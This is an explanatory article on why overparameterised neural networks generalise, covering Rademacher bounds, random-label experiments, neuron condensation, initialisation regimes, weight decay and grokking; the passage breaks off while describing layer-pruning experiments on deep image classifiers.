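# Why overparameterised neural networks generalise: correlated neurons, effective capacity and the rival explanations

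## Why good generalisation by very large networks was unexpected

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Networks for image recognition often have more parameters than training examples, which makes them overparameterised. Such a model can fit its examples without learning patterns that hold for new data, and statistics textbooks long warned against building one. Yet overparameterised networks usually generalise, meaning that they predict well on data not used in training. One proposed explanation, which has several rivals, is that training makes a network's neurons respond alike, so that the network uses far less capacity than its parameter count suggests.

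### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons that read the same inputs side by side form a layer, and their number is the layer's width. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Leaving out the constants, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write the whole network as

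f(x; θ) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ_1(W_1 x) ⋯ )),

where the matrix W_l holds the weights of layer l, σ_l is that layer's nonlinear function, and θ stands for all the weights together. The count grows quickly. With 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 10 outputs, a network already has 505,000 weights.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. Gradient descent computes how the average loss on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the average loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.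 Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example.

### The classical guarantee

If a function is fixed in advance, low training error is good evidence that it will do well on new data, just as a poll is good evidence about an electorate. But training picks the function after seeing the data. If the class of available functions is rich enough, one of them will fit the training data by luck, so classical theory measures how rich the class is.

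Rademacher complexity does this with coin flips. Give each of n training inputs a random label σᵢ, +1 or −1, find the function in the class H that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of flipping:

Rad(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For classifiers that output +1 or −1, a value near 0 means that no function in the class can follow noise, and a value of 1 means that some function matches every possible sequence of flips. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

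expected error on new data ≤ training error + Rad(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

An older measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, is the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. The Rademacher complexity is at most on the order of √(d log(n/d)/n), so the guarantee becomes useful once the number of examples n is well above d. Bartlett and colleagues report that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with p weights and L layers grows roughly as p times L. On this analysis, a network needs many more examples than weights.

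The guarantee already fails for a class of networks with three neurons. Take c(x) = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(x − 1) + w₃ReLU(x − 2) and the training inputs 1, 2 and 3. The outputs are w₁, 2w₁ + w₂ and 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃, so the weights can be chosen to fit any three targets. For example, the weights 1, −3 and 4 fit the labels +1, −1 and +1. Because the class can fit all eight labellings, its Rademacher complexity on these inputs is 1, and the right-hand side of the bound is above 1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about a fourth input.

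*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved the general version of this. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. Deeper networks can need even fewer weights. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) reviews a deep construction for well-separated points in which the number of weights grows only as the square root of the number of points, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the input dimension.

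Even in the classical theory, the number of parameters was an imperfect measure of capacity. The functions sign(sin(wx)) have a single parameter w but an infinite VC dimension, and some capacity bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. For one kind of two-layer network, with a smooth bounded nonlinearity and a cap B on the total size of each neuron's input weights, Bartlett and colleagues give a Rademacher complexity of at most B√(2 log(2d)/n), however many neurons there are. Bounds of this type might explain why large networks with small weights generalise, but not when the network fits noisy labels exactly. The bounds then cannot fall below a constant set by the noise, no matter how much data there is.

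### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues turned the coin-flip definition into an experiment on working networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard architectures on the result with the same settings as before. The architectures were two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image (reduced versions of the well-known Inception and AlexNet designs), and two plain fully connected networks. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 90% error. These are the results with explicit regularisation switched off:

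| Network | Parameters | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

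Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and images of pure Gaussian noise. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the corrupted share grew. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels without retuning.

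Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, can improve generalisation, but it did not reliably prevent memorisation in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They tested three methods: weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, random cropping together with weight decay cut Inception's test error from 14.25% to 10.95%. On ImageNet, the three methods together raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the accuracy without them was already some 600 times better than chance. Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

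Test error rose from 14% to 90% between the two runs, although the architecture, parameter count and optimiser stayed the same. No quantity that depends only on those three things can explain the difference. The 2021 restatement, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, makes this a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. The measure must take different values on real and randomised data, and VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not.

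### Do networks memorise real data too?

So the capacity to memorise is real. It doesn't follow that a network fits photographs of cats and lorries in the way it fits noise, and Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, set out to compare the two. They separated representational capacity, everything a network could compute under some setting of its weights, from effective capacity, which belongs to a training procedure A (the network plus the way of training it):

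EC(A) = { h | there is a dataset D such that h ∈ A(D) }.

Effective capacity is the set of functions that the training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. Ordinary networks can be trained to fit random labels, so by this definition their effective capacity is also large enough to memorise. If reduced capacity explains generalisation, as the correlated-neuron explanation proposes, the reduction must therefore depend on the data as well as on the network and its training. It must occur on real data and be absent, or much weaker, on noise.

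There is direct evidence that networks learn real data differently from noise. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts. On real data, some examples were classified correctly nearly every time and others almost never, as one would expect if the network was picking up patterns that some examples share. When the inputs were noise, the variation between examples was about what chance alone would produce. They also trained networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. These networks learned patterns first and fitted the noise later, with accuracy on clean held-out data peaking before the network had fitted most of its training set and then declining. Over the same period, more images came to lie close to a boundary between predicted classes, a sign that the function was becoming more complicated. Dropout could hold back the fitting of random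 labels with little loss of performance on real ones, so regularisation has more influence on memorisation than the 2016 results alone would suggest.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on true labels stayed close to one another. So when the labels are random, the training data don't determine what a network does on unseen images, and its behaviour there depends on its starting weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. Low rank means that relatively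 few independent directions account for most of what a layer computes. A reduced-capacity explanation requires this kind of dependence on the data, but the result doesn't establish that low rank causes good generalisation.

It is still unclear how dataset size affects the number of epochs a network needs to memorise arbitrary labels. Arpit and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets took more epochs, which fits the idea that a network has to memorise each arbitrary label separately. Attri and Guth found that wide convolutional networks needed fewer epochs as the set of randomly labelled images grew. The two studies used different networks, data and batch sizes, and nobody has yet identified the mechanism behind the newer result.

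Networks trained on real data also retain details of individual examples, not only general patterns. Becker and colleagues trained an image classifier on the true ImageNet labels and attached an extra output layer to predict an arbitrary label assigned to each training image. The extra layer could not influence the rest of the network, but it learned to predict about 70% of the arbitrary labels correctly. The same layer failed when the classifier's weights were left at their random starting values, so training on true labels had evidently produced internal features specific enough to tell individual images apart. Penalising this specificity raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5%, to 68.5%, but lowered it for a different network on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset. Memorisation can evidently coexist with good generalisation, and sometimes seems to help it.

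### Oversized networks in the 1990s

Practitioners had run into the puzzle long before the 2016 experiment made it famous. In 1989 Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, cited the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb that a network should have ten training samples for every weight. Their own speech-recognition networks had far fewer samples per weight. Yet going from 20 to 200 hidden neurons, which multiplied the weights tenfold, lowered test accuracy only from 62.7% to 59.6% when they stopped training once test performance ceased to improve. On artificial data, where they let training continue, the largest network's accuracy dropped from 40.5% to 28.1%.

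Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, used no such safeguard beyond a limit on the number of updates. They generated data from a "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons and trained "student" networks with 10 to 50. Students with 30 hidden neurons did best on average with 200 training points, and those with 40 did best with 2,000 or 20,000, although 10 would have been enough to reproduce the teacher exactly. In a face-recognition task with 50 training images, the largest network they tried, with 18,210 weights (364 per image), did best.

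Part of their explanation was that larger networks are easier to train. None of the students reached zero training error, though it was possible in principle, and Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage of size to disappear if the small networks could be trained perfectly. They also compared the students' weights with the teacher's in a smaller version of the task. The extra weights contributed little to the output, but the extra neurons did not look like duplicates of one another. Lawrence and colleagues thought the artificial task might be the reason, but this early observation still fits poorly with the idea that surplus neurons become copies.

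In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles trained networks of 2 to 800 hidden neurons on seven problems with 100 to 1,000 training points. The largest networks had about 100,000 parameters. They used early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data peaks. Networks that were too large did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many trials to confirm.

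They then compared an 800-neuron network after each epoch of training with the best networks of 10, 25, 50 and more neurons on NETtalk, a task of converting spelling to pronunciation. The large network's predictions were closest first to those of the 10-neuron network, then to those of the 25-neuron network, and so on up. It was passing through models much like those of smaller networks during training, which is consistent with Weigend's 1993 work on the effective number of hidden units. The training method also mattered. On one test problem, conjugate gradient, a faster alternative to plain gradient descent, reached lower training error but overfitted significantly more.

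Early stopping makes these results less surprising than the later ones, because it ends training before a network fits the training data as closely as it could. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label and still classified most new images correctly.

### From the size of the class to the choice of function

Not everyone accepts that there is a mystery here. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no neurons in it, reproduces the results with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. Wilson also argues that decades-old theory covers the case, provided one uses the right part of it. Instead of measuring the whole class, assign each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least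 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

We can assign large weights to functions with short descriptions, so the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. Suppose a classifier fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If it compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound puts its error at no more than about 26% (with δ = 0.05). If it is instead stored at 32 bits for each of Inception's 1.6 million parameters, the bound is about 19, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. Wilson cites a real bound of this kind, which guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. The approach also passes the random-label test, because a network that has memorised noise doesn't compress well.

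This is a good reply to the claim that no existing theory can accommodate large networks. It doesn't explain why training ends at a compressible function when so many incompressible ones fit the data equally well, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger models tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

There are four main explanations for why these networks generalise. One is that neurons in the same layer become near-copies of each other during training, so a wide network behaves like a much narrower one. Another is implicit regularisation, the idea that gradient descent favours simple solutions even without a penalty for complexity. The volume hypothesis gives the training algorithm a smaller role. It holds that the parameter settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the data, so even a random search would tend to find one. The fourth is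 based on double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size where it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further.

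## First view: training turns neurons into near-copies of one another

One ReLU neuron can do the work of two that point in the same direction. Suppose two neurons have input weights αw and w, where α is a positive number, and output weights a₁ and a₂, the weights that multiply their activations in the next layer. Because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z),

a₁ReLU(αw·x) + a₂ReLU(w·x) = (αa₁ + a₂)ReLU(w·x).

The two activations are proportional on every input, so a single neuron with output weight αa₁ + a₂ can replace both without changing the network's output. Here, a neuron's bias (its constant term) is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. For other nonlinear functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, the merger is only approximate.

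During training, the neurons in a layer often gather into a few clusters, and the neurons within each cluster have nearly the same direction or output. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) call this behaviour condensation and review the research on it in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. A layer's effective width is the number of neurons left after merging those that perform the same function.

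The saving can be large. A network with one input and 100 hidden neurons has 300 parameters, because each neuron has an input weight, a bias and an output weight. If the neurons condense into four groups, four neurons with 12 parameters compute the same function, which has four kinks where the network could have had 100 before training. One of each neuron's three parameters is redundant, because doubling its input weight and bias while halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. The remaining 8 numbers determine where the four kinks lie and how much the slope changes at each.

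Making neurons near-copies of one another does not in itself lower the loss, since a network can fit its data equally well with 100 different neurons. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why gradient descent would make neurons similar.

### Why small neurons turn in the same few directions

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found such a reason for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They trained a network of 200 hidden neurons on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. When the starting weights were very small, the network usually learned the straight lines joining the points. With larger starting weights, it learned a much more irregular curve through them.

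Write the network as f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢReLU(wᵢ·x) and train it on examples (x_k, y_k) with squared error and very small steps. At first the output is close to zero, because each neuron's contribution is a product of two small weights. The errors y_k − f(x_k) are then almost equal to the labels y_k and stay so for a while. During that time, gradient descent changes neuron i according to

daᵢ/dt = wᵢ·Dᵢ and dwᵢ/dt = aᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ = Σ y_k x_k over the examples on which neuron i is active.

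No other neuron appears in these equations. Two neurons that are active on the same examples have the same D. There are finitely many sets of examples, so there are finitely many vectors D.

The next step is to separate each neuron's size from its direction. The difference aᵢ² − |wᵢ|² stays constant during training and starts near zero, so Maennel and colleagues take |aᵢ| and |wᵢ| to be equal. Writing u for the direction of wᵢ, and leaving out the subscripts, a neuron with a positive output weight then obeys

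du/dt = D − (D·u)u and d(log|w|)/dt = D·u.

Both right-hand sides change sign if the output weight is negative. The first equation doesn't contain the neuron's size, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. Once the neuron points along D, its size grows exponentially at a rate close to |D|. A neuron that starts a thousand times smaller therefore takes about ln(1000)/|D|, or 6.9/|D|, longer to affect the output, which gives it that much more time to turn.

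The expression D − (D·u)u is the part of D at right angles to u, so the neuron turns until it points along D. On the way it may become active on a new example or inactive on an old one, which changes D. Taken together, these moves amount to climbing the function

G(u) = Σ_k y_k ReLU(u·x_k)

over all directions u, while neurons with negative output weights descend it. G measures how well a neuron's activations match the labels. It depends only on the training data and has finitely many isolated peaks and troughs. Almost every neuron ends up near one of them. The exceptions are neurons that are active on no training example, which receive no gradient and remain too small to matter.

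The loss falls appreciably only then. The groups grow at different rates, and the one with the largest |D| affects the output first. Maennel and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the trained network converges to one of finitely many functions, each determined by the set of peaks and troughs that the neurons occupy. A wider layer puts more neurons into each group but adds no functions to the list. When K training inputs lie on a line, each function on the list has at most 2K + 1 kinks.

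Too much condensation can prevent a network from fitting its data. For the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with labels 2, 1 and 2, G has a single peak, at the direction with zero input weight and positive bias, and no isolated trough. Neurons with positive output weights become constant, and those with negative output weights switch off. The network learns the constant 5/3, which leaves errors of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. These errors cancel in the gradient, so training stops there regardless of the layer's width.

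This is an artefact of assuming infinitely small starting weights. When the weights are small but not infinitely so, the turning stage ends sooner and leaves a few neurons pointing in other directions, and these can grow later. Maennel and colleagues imitated this by growing a network one neuron at a time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the grown networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones when training examples were plentiful, and used very few neurons relative to the number of examples. They did clearly worse with fewer examples, so the idealised account describes only part of what gradient descent does.

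A short list of possible functions also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Joining the training points with straight lines gives exactly one function for any dataset, even one with random labels. That function predicts well only if the true function is reasonably smooth, and Maennel and colleagues left open whether their networks have a similar property. In one encouraging experiment, they sampled training points from a W-shaped function, and the neurons' kinks gathered at the bends of the W. The number of groups depended on the function's shape and not on the number of examples, as a reduced-capacity explanation requires.

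### Exact fits that training avoids

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simple case, fitting the data does not force the neurons to align. The networks learn a linear function, βθ·x, from Gaussian inputs. Two neurons can fit this function exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and to do so one must point along θ and the other along −θ.

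With four neurons there are infinitely many other exact fits. For example, to represent 2x₁, one opposite pair of neurons can compute x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, although no neuron's weight vector points along x₁. The loss and every gradient are zero at such a fit, so SGD would never leave it. Yet Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, at every width, SGD from sufficiently small starting weights brings every neuron close to θ or −θ, while the error on new data becomes as small as one likes. Their SGD uses no weight decay, updates both layers together and takes one example at a time.

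The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, for which the vector D, averaged over the data, is proportional to θ for every neuron, whatever its current direction. Real data lack this symmetry, and ordinary least squares would learn a linear function directly. The theorem is useful because it isolates the effect of the training path.

There is little theory for deeper networks. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that the analysis of early alignment holds only while the outputs are small, and describes extending it beyond two layers as a widely open problem.

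### Few groups at first, more as training goes on

In networks with small starting weights, neurons condense into a few groups early in training, and the number of groups then grows as needed to fit the data. Xu, Zhang and Zhou show this with a network of 100 neurons and starting weights of about 0.0001, trained on a target made of four ReLU terms. The neurons that were active on some of the data first gathered in very few directions, and more directions appeared as training continued. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses the smallest case, in which two neurons learn to imitate two others. From small starting weights, the two learning neurons first come together and then split apart.

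The equations above explain the later growth. Once the first group of neurons has fitted what it can, the errors no longer equal the labels. These errors replace the labels in D and G, so the peaks and troughs move and neurons can settle in new places. The function gains kinks only as they are needed to reduce the remaining errors. This agrees with the finding by Caruana and colleagues in 2000 that a large network passed through models resembling those of smaller networks.

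One reason to train a wide network, even if the result is equivalent to a small one, is that the small one gets stuck more easily during training. If a narrow network has reached a point where its gradient is zero, we can split one of its neurons into two with the same input weights and divide the output weight between them. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero, so a wide network has all the stopping points of the narrower ones. But the split never removes a downhill direction and can add some, so the wide network may be able to continue from a point where the narrow one is stuck.

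Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained ReLU networks of several widths 50 times each on the same target. Networks of all widths tended to linger at similar loss values, but the wider ones spent more of their training at the low values. This supports Lawrence and colleagues' 1997 suggestion that extra neurons help because they make training easier. On this account, condensation keeps the learned function simple despite the extra neurons.

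### Starting weights and dropout

Whether neurons condense depends heavily on how large their weights are at the start. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped this dependence for networks of the form

f(x) = (1/α) Σ_k a_k ReLU(w_k·x), with m hidden neurons.

The output weights a_k start as Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation β₁, and the input weights with standard deviation β₂. As the layer's width m grows, β₁β₂/α scales as m^(−γ) and β₁/β₂ as m^(−γ′). A larger γ means each neuron contributes less at the start, and a larger γ′ means the output weights start smaller relative to the input weights.

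Luo and colleagues then asked how far the input weights move during training, relative to their starting size. As m goes to infinity, there are two main cases:

- If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the relative change goes to zero. This is the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like a fixed linear model in its parameters. So many neurons share the work that each has to move only slightly.
- If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the relative change goes to infinity. This is the condensed regime.

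On the boundary between them, which Luo and colleagues call critical, the weights change by an amount comparable to their starting size. Several standard ways of setting the starting weights have a definite place on the map:

| Starting scheme | γ | γ′ | Regime for very wide layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/2 | 1/2 | Lazy |
| He | 1/2 | 1/2 | Lazy |
| Neural tangent kernel | 1/2 | 0 | Lazy |
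| Xavier | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | Critical |

Luo and colleagues showed the difference by fitting four points with 1,000 neurons and γ′ = 0. At γ = 0.5, the neurons' directions hardly changed and the learned curve was jagged. At γ = 1, the curve was smooth. At γ = 1.75, the neurons that contributed noticeably to the output lay in a few directions, and the curve was made up of straight segments. The theorem for the condensed regime proves that the weights move far, but the evidence that they gather into groups comes only from experiments.

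The table counts against a general claim that gradient descent makes neurons alike. None of the five schemes lies inside the condensed regime, so the infinite-width theory doesn't clearly predict condensation under plain gradient descent for any of them. Practical networks have finite width and usually many layers, and their training often involves more than plain gradient descent, so the map alone can't establish whether their neurons condense. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress. Very small starting weights also make training take longer to get going.

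Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout also makes the input weights of hidden neurons condense in isolated directions, even when the starting weights have an ordinary size. In the experiments that Xu, Zhang and Zhou reproduce, training with dropout reached a low loss sooner than training from small starting weights.

Spreading a job over many similar neurons lowers the expected loss under dropout. Suppose dropout removes each neuron with probability one half and doubles the outputs of the rest. A neuron that normally contributes c to the output now contributes either 0 or 2c, which has variance c². With squared error, this variance adds directly to the expected loss. Two copies that contribute c/2 each add only c²/2 in total, and n copies that contribute c/n each add c²/n. In ordinary training, spreading the job this way doesn't lower the loss.

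### How many directions can survive

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove a limit on the number of directions that doesn't require small starting weights. Their network has N neurons and the mean-field scaling from the table:

h(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

They train it on M examples by SGD with weight decay of strength λ, and add Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The noise level is 1/β. As N goes to infinity, a probability distribution ρ over the parameters θ = (a, w, b) can stand in for the list of neurons. Training then moves ρ towards the minimum of a quantity called the free energy:

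F(ρ) = (1/2M) Σⱼ (h(xⱼ; ρ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/2) ∫ ‖θ‖² dρ − (1/β) H(ρ).

The first term is the error on the training data and the second is weight decay. The term with H(ρ), the entropy of the distribution, comes from the noise. Entropy is larger when the neurons are more spread out. This term ensures that the free energy has only one minimum, so training ends at the same point from almost any reasonable start. Liang and colleagues then study how that end point changes as the noise goes to zero.

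In outline, the reason for condensation is as follows. Consider the cost of a single neuron while the others stay fixed, and write z for its input weights and bias together. As long as it is active on the same examples, its cost is

λ[a(v·z) + (a² + |z|²)/2],

where v is a vector computed from the network's errors on those examples. The cheapest output weight is a = −v·z, which leaves a cost of (λ/2)(|z|² − (v·z)²). If v is shorter than 1, this is positive for every z except zero, and weight decay shrinks the neuron away. If v has length exactly 1, the cost is zero along the line through v and positive everywhere else, so only neurons on that line survive. If a neuron could lower its cost by growing without limit, the distribution would not be at its minimum. Each set of active examples therefore supports at most one direction.

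Let P be the number of ways a hyperplane (a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on) can split the training inputs into two sides without touching any of them. Either side can be the active one, so there are 2P possible sets of active examples. One of these is the empty set, and a neuron that is active on no example shrinks to zero. That leaves at most 2P − 1 directions, however wide the network is. No two of these directions have the same sign (positive, negative or zero) on every training input.

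The counting convention matters. Swapping the two sides doesn't make a new split, but putting all the points on one side does count as a split. For M points in d dimensions with no special alignments, the number is

P = C(M − 1, 0) + C(M − 1, 1) + ⋯ + C(M − 1, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ten points on a line have nine gaps between neighbours, plus the split that leaves all ten on one side. So P = 10 and the bound is 19 directions. In the plane, P = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 and the bound is 91. Anyone who counted the two orders of each split separately would get 39 and 183 instead.

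As the number of input dimensions rises, the bound quickly becomes too large to be a useful limit. Ten points in nine or more dimensions can be split in every possible way, so P = 512 and the bound is 1,023. In general, once d is at least M − 1, the bound is 2^M − 1. But M neurons are enough to give M distinct points any labels, as in the memorising networks that Zhang and colleagues constructed in 2016, so the bound allows far more directions than memorisation needs. The bound is still too large when there are more examples than dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. For that many points with no special alignments, the bound has about 5,000 digits.

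A deeper problem, even for ten points on a line, is that the bound is the same for true labels and random ones, because P depends on the inputs and not on the labels. The bound therefore can't explain why a network generalises in one case and not in the other, which is the test that Zhang and colleagues set. The number of directions a network actually uses might still differ between the two cases, but the theorem doesn't determine that number. Liang and colleagues agree that the bound is too weak to guarantee good generalisation. They think their separate limit on the steepness of the learned function, which tightens as weight decay gets stronger, is more useful for that purpose.

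The actual number of directions does seem to be small in simple cases. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points in the plane, with weight decay but no added noise. After two million steps, the neurons whose weights had not shrunk almost to zero lay in a few tight clusters, none more than 0.045 degrees across. The theoretical maximum for nine such points is 73 directions. The starting weights were small, about 0.001, so this run doesn't test the theorem's most distinctive feature, that the starting weights hardly matter.

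The theorem also covers only two-layer networks of infinite width at the end of training, and it needs some weight decay, though any positive amount will do. Liang and colleagues had to replace ReLU with smooth, bounded approximations and assume that the distribution of neurons converges as the approximation improves and the noise disappears. But the theorem holds for general training data in any number of dimensions, whereas most earlier proofs of this kind required special data or small starting weights.

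### Weight decay and the late fall in test error

The theorem describes where training ends but not how long it takes to get there. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, followed the process in networks that start in the lazy regime. Their main example has 200 neurons, one input and four training points, sampled from a function with two kinks. The starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.12, which corresponds to γ = 0.8 on the map by Luo and colleagues. Training went through three stages:

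1. **Fitting.** The network fitted the points within a few hundred steps, while the neurons' directions stayed scattered.
2. **Compression.** Until about step 16,000, weight decay shrank the neurons, and their directions began to narrow.
3. **Condensation.** The neurons' sizes then hardly changed, but their directions drew together into tight groups. The run ended at step 80,000.

Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's weights in proportion, so it can turn the neuron only indirectly. It pulls the weights towards zero, which leaves small errors on the training points. Those errors are roughly λK⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels and K is a matrix describing how strongly small changes in the weights affect the outputs. As the neurons shrink, K shrinks too, at first in proportion to e^(−2λt), and the errors grow.

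From this point, the mechanism resembles the one Maennel and colleagues found. Neurons turn towards the directions in which their activations best match the errors, and for n training points there are at most 4n such directions, however wide the network is. With small starting weights, the neurons turn before the network has fitted anything, so the errors are the labels themselves. In a lazy network with weight decay, the neurons turn much later, in response to the errors that remain after fitting.

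In a comparison run without weight decay, the same network fitted the points quickly but never condensed. In another, with small starting weights and no weight decay, the network condensed but took longer to fit the points. Weight decay therefore produced both a fast fit and condensation, though condensation came long after the fit.

The error on new inputs also fell late, as the learned function approached the target. Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting new cases well. It first drew attention in 2022, in networks that learned small arithmetic tasks. Grokking is useful for the correlated-neuron explanation because the network already fits the training data well when generalisation improves, so something else about the network must be responsible. In the four-point example, the neurons were merging over that period, but they were also shrinking for part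 of it, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

For the second and third stages, Xu, Lin and colleagues also had to assume that each neuron stays active on the same training points, and their proof for the third stage further requires its input and output weights to have equal size. In tests with three other target functions, the neurons again condensed late, but into more directions than the targets required. Weight decay also aligned the weights in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but there is no corresponding theory.

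*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains why the delay can be so long. It compares the fitting time, which a network needs to bring its training loss below a target, with the simplification time, which it needs to bring its internal structure close to a simpler form. For deep networks without nonlinear functions, and under assumptions about the late part of training, the fitting time grows with the logarithm of the required precision and the simplification time grows as a power of it. Each tenfold increase in precision therefore adds a fixed amount to the fitting time but multiplies the simplification time by a fixed factor. Simplification in this theory is a fall in rank caused by weight decay, not the merging of individual neurons.

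Tan and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training loss fell early and the test loss fell later under several strengths of weight decay. Their theorems apply to ReLU networks only while the neurons' activity on the training examples stays fixed. Tan and colleagues do not claim that falling rank is the only cause of grokking. Other researchers have observed grokking without any explicit regularisation, so weight decay can't fully explain the delay.

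## Duplicate neurons in deep image classifiers

Most condensation theory concerns two-layer networks, and its clearest demonstrations use only a few data points. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) looked for duplication in deep image classifiers. They deleted most of the neurons in a trained network's last hidden layer and measured how accurate the network remained.

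### Deleting most of the last layer

Each output of the network is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Doimo and colleagues picked w neurons from this layer at random, set the activations of the others to zero, and tested the network without retraining it. They did this with 500 random subsets for each value of w.

One of their networks was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, and learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Its input was ten numbers per image, giving the image's position along the ten directions in which the digits vary most. The main convolutional networks were Wide-ResNet-28s, a 28-layer design whose width is easy to change. They had 512 final neurons for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*,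 says such networks have more than 10 million parameters. All the networks were trained with weight decay and reached near-zero training error.

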